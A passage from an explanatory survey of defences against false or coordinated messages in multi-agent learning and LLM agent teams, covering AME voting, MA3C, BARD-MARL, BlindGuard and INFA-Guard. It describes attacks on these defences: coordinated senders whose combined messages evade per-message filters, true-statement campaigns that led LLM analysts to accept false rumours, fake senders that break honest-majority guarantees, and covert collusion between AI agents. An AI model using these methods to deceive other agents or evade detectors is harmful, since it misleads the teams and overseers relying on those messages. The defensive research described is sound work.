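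Active defence, the method from Yu, Qiu and colleagues that gives each message a reliability weight, has a related limitation. Its receiver adds up a separate list of preferences for each message. Write L(a, b) for how strongly the firefighter prefers east to west after receiving bits a and b. Since the contributions add up,

L(0, 0) + L(1, 1) = L(0, 1) + L(1, 0)

To go east only when the bits differ, the firefighter would need the left side to be negative and the right side positive, which is impossible. Two scouts therefore can't use an exclusive-or to influence this receiver, whether they are dishonest and want to steer it or honest and want to inform it.

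Rules that judge agents in pairs carry a similar risk. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Between Individual Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure the correlation between individual agents and drop messages between weakly correlated ones. Their method outperformed others in four environments that mixed cooperation and competition, so dropping these messages evidently did little harm there. But in the exclusive-or example, each scout's bit has zero correlation with the right direction, so a rule based on such correlations could drop both scouts' messages.

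Another approach is to train the receiver to combine messages. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Multi-agent Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*, argue that agents learn inefficiently when designers neglect this step. Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *TACTIC*, do this training before the agents learn any task. One network takes in an agent's partial view and all its incoming messages, and learns to produce the same internal features as another network that sees the whole state. A message that is useless alone can therefore still be valuable in combination with others. In StarCraft II battles, TACTIC's agents coped better than agents trained with earlier methods when their range of vision differed from the one in training. But TACTIC assumes a fully cooperative team and has no built-in defence against senders that together describe a false state.

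### Valuing messages by coalition

The Shapley value can also give credit to messages that are useful only together. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Communication via Shapley Message Value*, are a different team from the designers of the detector-and-reconstructor filter. For each group, or coalition, C of receiver i's teammates, they estimate how much the group's messages improve the receiver's action:

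vᵢ(C) = kᵢ · (Qᵢ with C's messages − Qᵢ with no messages)

Here Qᵢ is the training-time critic's estimate of how good the receiver's chosen action is, and kᵢ converts it to the scale of the team's reward. The Shapley message value of teammate j is the average of

vᵢ(C with j added) − vᵢ(C)

when teammates join the group one at a time in random order. The table applies this to two simple cases, in which a correct decision is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0.

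| Messages received | Value when the receiver needs both | Value when B copies A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each message | ½ | ½ |

If the receiver needs both messages, the second to arrive adds all the value, but if one is a copy of the other, the first to arrive does. Averaged over both arrival orders, each message is worth ½ in either case, so the filter keeps the complementary messages. But these values don't show whether the receiver should get both messages or only one.

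An exact calculation requires the full state, every message and a separate estimate for each possible group of teammates. Ten teammates can form 1,024 groups, so Xue, Yuan and colleagues sample as few as two per estimate. They also train a selector network to predict each teammate's value from the receiver's own observation. In use, the receiver requests messages only from teammates with positive predicted values. Because the selector chooses before any message arrives, it can't detect a suspicious combination of messages. They also drop messages at random during training so that each one becomes useful by itself, which discourages codes like the exclusive-or.

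In the first test, each of four listeners on a grid had to find its own speaker. The listeners learned to contact about one speaker each, which was ideal, and did much better than listeners that contacted all four speakers. But since each listener needed only one speaker's message, the task did not test complementary messages.

Their second task, Hallway, comes closer. Four agents must reach a goal at the same moment, and each sees only its own position. An agent next to the goal should step forward only if the other three are ready too, so it needs to hear from all of them. The agents learned not to communicate at the start, when they should all advance anyway, and to request messages as they neared the goal. They succeeded more often than agents that always asked everyone. Neither task included a dishonest sender.

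Estimating values for so many groups can also make training unstable. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this instability notorious and instead learns Shapley values by enforcing the properties that define them.

### Opening links together

A team can also learn which communication links should open together. Du, Liu and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning Correlated Communication Topology in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attention and gating methods model each link independently. This is true of TarMAC, but not of G2ANet, whose gates take an agent's other pairings into account.

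Suppose the firefighter needs messages from both A and B, and each link is open half the time. If the links open independently, both are open in a quarter of rounds. If they always open and close together, both are open in half the rounds, although the average number of messages is the same. Each link's marginal distribution is the same in both cases, and only the joint distribution differs.

FlowComm, a method by Du and colleagues, draws a random bit for every possible link, then passes the bits through four reversible layers. Each layer changes half of the bits based on the other half and on all the agents' observations, so training can make links depend on one another. Like MAGIC's scheduler, FlowComm needs information from every agent to choose the links.

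In the task used to test FlowComm, agents had to cover landmarks without colliding. The table shows average rewards over 50 runs, where values closer to zero are better.

| Method | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | −3.25 ± 0.46 | −5.06 ± 0.87 |
| IC3Net | −3.09 ± 0.33 | −3.64 ± 0.35 |
| FlowComm's base algorithm, no channel | −2.13 ± 0.07 | −2.39 ± 0.06 |
| FlowComm | −1.79 ± 0.05 | −2.10 ± 0.05 |

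Most of FlowComm's lead over IC3Net comes from its base algorithm, which exchanges no messages but still beat every communicating method except FlowComm. Adding FlowComm's channel improved the reward by 0.34 with four agents and 0.29 with six. The researchers did not test the same algorithm with independent links, so this gain may come from communication in general rather than from correlated links.

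The evidence that the links became correlated is better. In a version with eight agents, the links from one agent that could see more than the others to four of its teammates tended to open together. In the tests with four and six agents, about half of all links were open, which random choice would also produce. FlowComm selects which agents communicate but does not check whether their messages are true, and its tests included no attackers.

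### Tests with more than one attacker

There is little direct evidence on how coordinated senders affect learned protocols. Xue and colleagues, who designed the detector-and-reconstructor filter, assume that attackers don't cooperate, reasoning that malicious agents want to remain covert. This assumption excludes the attacks that a detector of single messages is least able to catch. It is also hard to guarantee, because two attackers that agree on a list of coin flips beforehand can coordinate without communicating during the mission.

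Their test with two attackers makes the same assumption. They added a fourth agent to two StarCraft II tasks designed for three, chose two agents at random to be malicious, and applied the single-attacker method to each. The attackers learned effective attacks in fewer steps, but the filter still restored coordination. With ordinary filter training, the team's expected return was 15.50 in one task and 17.03 in the other. Training the filter against a mix of attackers raised these returns to 15.86 and 18.39.

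Both attackers gained from the team's losses, so they may have learned to complement each other somewhat. The method also penalized each attacker for messages that differed greatly from its honest ones, but it did not train the two to hide an attack in the combination of their messages. A direct test would train two senders on a shared reward, penalize any change in either one's marginal distribution, and compare the damage they do with the damage done by two senders trained separately. None of the experiments described so far does this. The mathematics proves that per-message filters have this weakness, but it does not show how easily learning attackers would find it or how much harm they could do with it.

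Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue more broadly that security in multi-agent systems is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They also warn that even an observer who sees every message may be unable to tell coordination from innocent interaction, so comparing messages may not always reveal it. They present this as a threat to prepare for, not one that is already common.

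### False conclusions from true statements

Experiments with language models provide stronger evidence that a set of messages can mislead when no single message is false. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used posts and rumours about six real news events, such as the Germanwings plane crash. For each false rumour, a coordinated group of agents used several accounts to publish only true statements. Another language model, acting as a neutral analyst, read the posts, drew its own conclusions, and then answered whether the rumour was true. The study used five independent analysts for each rumour.

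Eight proprietary models accepted the false claim 74.4% of the time on average, with rates from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. Six models with downloadable weights averaged 70.6%. A filter that checked whether each post was true would have accepted all of the posts.

Two further results suggest that the combination of posts caused the false beliefs. The attack worked poorly with five posts or fewer. For one event, the success rate fell from 77.0% to 26.8% when a single model, rather than a coordinated group, prepared the posts, so most analysts were not already inclined to believe the rumours.

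Adding more analysts did not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues tried taking a majority vote among the five analysts, and they also tried using a separate judge model that was given both the posts and the analysts' reports. Both methods still accepted the false claims more than half the time. The analysts had all read the same selected posts, so their errors were not independent.

These results don't transfer directly to learned protocols, in which messages are usually vectors or bits rather than statements that a reader can check. They also come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Asking two of the models to reason step by step raised their rates of accepting the false claims from 67.8% to 70.9% and from 77.0% to 81.7%. The increases are small and come from a single event, but they suggest that more reasoning about how messages fit together doesn't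 by itself make a receiver safer.

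## Methods that compare messages with one another

Coordinated senders can each look honest, so a receiver needs a defence that doesn't depend on catching them one by one. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents such a defence, which limits how much any small set of senders can affect a decision. The method, called the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), makes the same decision many times, each time from only a few of the messages, and then takes a vote.

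### Deciding from small groups of messages

Suppose nine robots search a larger building, so each receives eight messages. AME works as follows:

1. During training, the receiver draws k of its messages at random at each step. It learns to act on those messages and its own history alone. There are no attackers at this stage.
2. In use, the receiver forms every possible group of k messages and runs the trained network once for each group.
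3. If the actions are discrete, such as a choice of room, each run casts one vote and the most popular action wins. If the actions are continuous, such as a speed, the receiver takes the median result.

Attackers can influence only the groups that contain a false message. If f of the n − 1 messages are false, the number of clean groups is

C(n − 1 − f, k) out of C(n − 1, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For eight messages, this gives:

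| Messages per group, k | All groups | Clean groups, 1 false message | Clean groups, 2 false messages | Clean groups, 3 false messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

Larger groups give the network more information per run, but a smaller share of them are clean, meaning free of attackers' messages. Sun and colleagues use the largest group size k for which more than half of the groups are clean. With eight messages and two attackers, that is k = 2.

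### The guarantee for the median

With two false messages and k = 2, 15 of the 28 groups are clean. When the 28 results are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is halfway between the 14th and the 15th. If all 13 contaminated groups give results above every clean one, the clean results take the first 15 places, so both middle results are clean. If the contaminated results are all below the clean ones, the clean results take the last 15 places, which also include the 14th and 15th. If the contaminated results are split between the two ends, the median still stays within the range of the clean results.

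With k = 3, only 20 of the 56 groups are clean. The attackers can push the other 36 results above the clean ones and take both middle places, the 28th and 29th, so the guarantee fails. In general, it requires

C(n − 1 − f, k) > ½ · C(n − 1, k)

With k = 1, this holds whenever fewer than half of the messages are false.

The proof doesn't depend on what the attackers send, so it holds even if they coordinate perfectly. But it guarantees only that the result stays within the range of the clean messages, which may not make it accurate. In the earlier example of ten speed sensors, six of them honest, the four false readings would raise the median to about 51.8 km/h. That is slightly further from the true 50 than the average, 51.5. The median's advantage is that four false readings can't push it to 500, as they could the average.

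A value between two good actions can also be a bad action. If some clean groups lead a robot to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median may take it straight into the obstacle. Sun and colleagues therefore bound the loss of long-term reward by

(ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the clean range, and ε_P is the largest difference in their effects on the next state. V_max is the largest possible long-term reward, and γ is the discount factor. The bound can be too loose to help. If γ is 0.99, V_max is 50, ε_R is 0.1 and ε_P is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 59.5, which exceeds V_max.

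### The guarantee for voting

When the receiver votes, the winning action must have more votes than there are contaminated groups:

votes > C(n − 1, k) − C(n − 1 − f, k)

With eight messages, two attackers and k = 2, that means at least 14 votes out of 28. The attackers affect only 13 groups, so at least one of the 14 votes came from a clean group. The receiver can check this at every step by counting votes, as long as it has not underestimated the number of attackers.

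At k = 3, the median guarantee fails. The voting guarantee can still hold, but only if the winning action gets at least 37 of the 56 votes. The clean groups cast only 20, so the attackers can prevent any action from reaching 37.

Requiring only one clean vote is also a low standard. Suppose 13 clean groups lead the firefighter west and 2 lead it east. If the attackers turn all 13 contaminated groups to the east, east wins by 15 votes to 13 and meets the condition, because 2 of its votes are clean. If all 15 clean groups agreed on west, the attackers would lose 15 to 13, so voting works best when the honest messages agree.

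If the condition holds at every step, the receiver's total reward is at least the lowest it could have earned by acting on random clean groups. That minimum may be low, because an unlucky series of groups could leave out every useful message.

### Tests with up to three attackers

Sun and colleagues tested AME in two main tasks, each with k = 2. In FoodCollector, nine agents look for food of their own colour and avoid poison. An agent that sees food of another agent's colour tells that agent where the food is. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers. Each distributor reports the demand it has seen and loses points when its stock doesn't match demand.

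Some attackers followed simple rules, such as sending random messages or swapping the figures for the most and least popular products. Others were trained with reinforcement learning to minimize one victim's reward. Because these attackers all gained from the same victim's losses, they had an incentive to work together.

With one or two attackers, AME's reward was close to its reward without an attack. With three, fewer than half the groups are clean (10 of 28 in FoodCollector and 15 of 36 in InventoryManager), so the median guarantee no longer holds. AME still did better than an undefended agent and an agent trained against two learned attackers. Under strong attacks, both agents sometimes did worse than one with no communication channel. AME can succeed beyond its guarantee because the proof assumes that attackers fully control every group they enter, but in practice an honest message there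 can still influence the result.

Some of the benefit comes from reading fewer messages rather than from voting. The researchers also ran the network on a single random pair of messages, so there was no vote. In FoodCollector, this agent still earned much more under attack than the undefended one, though less than with all 28 pairs. When two of eight messages are false, a random pair contains no false message 54% of the time, while the undefended agent reads both false messages at every step.

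The researchers designed the message formats in both tasks. In a third task, nine agents saw small patches of a handwritten digit and exchanged learned messages. AME identified digits well even when six of the eight messages were random. Random messages rarely support the same wrong answer, but six coordinated ones could have decided the vote.

### The lone scout

AME assumes that honest messages overlap enough to support similar decisions. This assumption suits InventoryManager, where every distributor's report is an estimate of the same demand, but it may not hold at all for a search team. Suppose eight scouts all send honest messages, but only one has seen that a floor is about to collapse, and the other seven haven't been near it. That scout's message appears in only 7 of the 28 pairs of messages. Even if all 7 lead the receiver to stop, the other 21 lead it to carry on, so it walks onto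 the floor.

Changing the size of the groups doesn't solve this. Any one sender appears in a share of the groups equal to

k / (n − 1)

To protect the median from a single liar, the share of groups containing any one message must be below one half. But a lone honest witness appears in the same share of groups, so it is outvoted whenever the others agree. With eight messages and groups of k = 5, the scout would appear in 35 of the 56 groups and prevail, but so would a lone liar. If a designer instead made the robot stop at any single report of danger, one dishonest scout could halt the search at any time.

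Yu and colleagues found this weakness when they compared AME with their own method, active defence. AME gave some protection from attacks but performed badly when there were none. They attribute this to agents missing information that only one sender had. One of their tasks, Treasure Hunt, depends on such information, because each of five agents knows where one treasure is but can't collect it, so the others have to rely on that agent's message.

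Their attacks also sometimes exceeded what AME can withstand. If the attacker has a 30% chance of altering each message, at least two of a receiver's four messages are altered 35% of the time. This may explain part of AME's losses under attack, but not its poor results when there was no attack.

Messages that are useful only together, like the two reports about the broken window, do even worse than a lone report, because only one of the 28 pairs contains both. If a decision requires three messages, no pair contains all of them.

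### Counting real senders

AME also needs an honest majority. Its guarantee depends on the number of senders, like the limit on traitors among the Byzantine generals, so an attacker can defeat it by inventing senders. If the two attackers add one fake robot, the receiver has nine messages, three of them false. Only 15 of the 36 pairs then contain no false message, so the median guarantee no longer holds. With four fake robots, half of the twelve messages are false, and even k = 1 gives no protection. A designer therefore has to tie each message to a real robot, for example by giving every robot its own cryptographic key before the mission.

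Even real, honest senders can outvote the truth if they share a mistake, such as one caused by the same faulty camera software.

Sun and colleagues also suggest using the comparison to find attackers. With k = 1, the receiver works out the action that each message would lead to by itself, then measures how far each action is from the median. In a test with two false senders and six honest ones, the false senders' actions were further from the median on average. With 29 messages and three liars, removing one liar raises the largest group size that the median guarantee allows from five to eight. However, the lone scout's warning would also be far from the median, so this test could remove the sender the team most needs.

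### Training against attackers that work together

A team can also be trained against coordinated attackers. In tests by Sun and colleagues, agents trained against learned attackers were no more robust than agents with no defence. The researchers suggest that the agents had trouble adapting because the team was large, any sender could be sending false messages, and a false message could differ completely from the original.

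In *Communication-Robust Multi-Agent Learning by Adaptable Auxiliary Multi-Agent Adversary Generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) train the attackers as a cooperative team, using a method called MA3C. The attackers share the goal of disrupting the other team's coordination, and each communication channel can carry a different attack. Without a shared goal, attacks can cancel out. If one false message sends the firefighter east and another sends it west, the firefighter may end up following the honest messages. Attackers rewarded only when the firefighter goes wrong can learn to send it the same way.

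A team trained against one set of attackers may learn a defence that works only against them. Yuan and colleagues therefore keep a population of attackers and use an evolutionary method to produce new ones. They alternate between training the attackers and training the team, so the attackers adapt to the team's latest defences. On several benchmarks, their method, MA3C, was at least as robust as the methods they compared it with. According to the press service AlphaGalileo, the trained team could also transfer its robustness to new tasks after a little further training.

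These overall results don't show how much the attackers' cooperation contributed, because MA3C also makes the attackers more varied and keeps replacing them. Practice against attackers doesn't give a guarantee like AME's, but it lets the receiver keep using all its messages at once, without having to ignore a lone scout.

### Comparing how agents behave

A detector can also compare what agents do. BARD-MARL, the traffic-light detector from Murimi, uses two kinds of evidence. For the first, it sorts all the lights' observations into eight typical situations and records how each light moves from one combination of situation and action to the next, along with other measures, such as how often a light repeats its most common action. An algorithm called an isolation forest then repeatedly splits the lights into groups at random on these measures. A light that ends up alone after only a few splits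 is unusual.

The second kind of evidence comes from the communication network, which gives each link a probability q of being open. BARD-MARL measures how far q is from a default of 0.2:

q · log(q / 0.2) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / 0.8)

This is 0 when q is 0.2 and about 1.15 when q is 0.9. The version that uses only this evidence treats the lights with the largest totals as the most suspicious.

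Murimi tested the detector on 100 lights with four kinds of fault. In the coordinated attack, the faulty lights all aimed for the same signal phase. In the fixed-action attack, each faulty light always used one phase. A third attack inverted a light's queue readings, and a fourth added random noise to them. Each score in the table is the chance that the detector ranks a faulty light as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores are averaged over tests with 10%, 20% and 30% of the lights faulty.

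| Evidence | Coordinated | Fixed action | Inverted readings | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link probabilities | 0.341 | 0.340 | 0.331 | 0.348 |
| Behaviour | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.503 | 0.524 |
| Both | 0.889 | 0.905 | 0.571 | 0.541 |

Link probabilities alone scored 0.34 on coordinated attacks, so honest lights usually looked more suspicious than faulty ones. Reversing the ranking would have raised the score to 0.66, but a designer couldn't have known to do this. With 25 lights and inverted readings, link probabilities alone scored 0.72 without the reversal.

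Combining both kinds of evidence gave a score of 0.89 on coordinated attacks, only slightly above the 0.88 from behaviour alone. When 10% of the lights were faulty, the combined version flagged ten lights, about eight of which were faulty.

These results don't show that BARD-MARL detects coordination. Its scores on fixed-action attacks were almost the same, so it may have detected only that some lights no longer responded to traffic, which a single light's record would show. Behavioural evidence would also be much weaker against the attacker that Xue, Qiu and colleagues trained, which changed an agent's messages but not its movements. As described earlier, cutting the flagged lights' links did not reliably help.

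### Detectors for teams of language models

BlindGuard, the detector from Miao and colleagues that learns only from normal conversations, judges each language model against the rest of its team. It turns each agent's response into a vector, then combines this with the average vector of the agent's neighbours and the average of the whole team. A trained network converts the result into a new vector zᵢ. The agent's suspicion score is

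sᵢ = −(1/n) · Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The less an agent resembles the others, the higher its score.

This score can favour coordinated attackers over an honest agent reporting alone. Suppose, for simplicity, that a team has eight agents and the similarity between any two is 1 if they make the same claim and 0 otherwise. Four honest agents report no danger, three attackers make the same false claim, and one scout reports a hazard that only it has seen. Counting each agent's similarity to itself, the average is 4/8 for each of the four honest agents, 3/8 for each attacker and 1/8 for the scout. The scout therefore looks the most suspicious, and the attackers look less so because they agree with one another.

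Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on teams in which they had compromised three agents with malicious instructions, false memories or harmful tools. BlindGuard cut the links of the three agents it ranked as most suspicious. In one set of tests, teams of GPT-4o-mini agents, some with malicious instructions, answered common-sense questions in a star network. After three rounds, the attack succeeded 50.3% of the time with no defence and 22.0% with BlindGuard. G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that learns from labelled attackers, reduced it to 19.3%.

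Labels were less useful when the attack changed. After training on malicious instructions, G-Safeguard ranked agents with false memories above honest ones only 60% to 64% of the time, depending on the network. BlindGuard did so 73% to 79% of the time. Its detection was also much worse without the neighbour and team averages, which is good evidence that comparing agents helped. But the attacks came from existing collections and did not adapt to the detector. BlindGuard also flagged exactly as many agents as the researchers had compromised, a number a real team wouldn't know.

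Cutting off attackers may come too late if they have already convinced other agents. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which start out honest but adopt a false claim and pass it on. When the researchers dealt only with the attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for false memories and 30% higher for harmful tools than when they dealt with both groups.

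Their detector, INFA-Guard, follows how each agent's responses change from round to round and estimates two probabilities, that the agent is an attacker and that it is infected. It also uses the network's links, because an infected agent must have caught the false claim from a neighbour. Training therefore adds a penalty for each agent i:

P_inf(i) · (1 − A)² · (1 − B)²

Here P_inf(i) is the estimated probability that agent i is infected, A is the highest probability among its neighbours of being an attacker, and B is the highest probability among them of being infected. If P_inf(i) is 0.8 and both A and B are 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If A rises to 0.9, the penalty falls below 0.01. The detector thus learns not to label an agent as infected unless at least one neighbour is also likely to be an attacker or infected.

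INFA-Guard replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and uses a language model to remove malicious content from infected agents' responses. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after three rounds in teams of randomly linked GPT-4o-mini agents.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
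| Malicious instructions, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Malicious instructions, grade-school maths | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmful tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard helped most against harmful tools and false memories, and did no better than G-Safeguard on the maths problems. Like G-Safeguard, it needs labelled attacks for training. When a lone scout persuades a neighbour of an unexpected truth, INFA-Guard may mistake the scout for an attacker infecting an honest agent. If it then replaces the scout with a copy of another agent, the team loses the only report of the hazard.

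*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows that a partner's reactions can reveal a private convention that the message text does not. Detectors can therefore examine reactions as well as messages.
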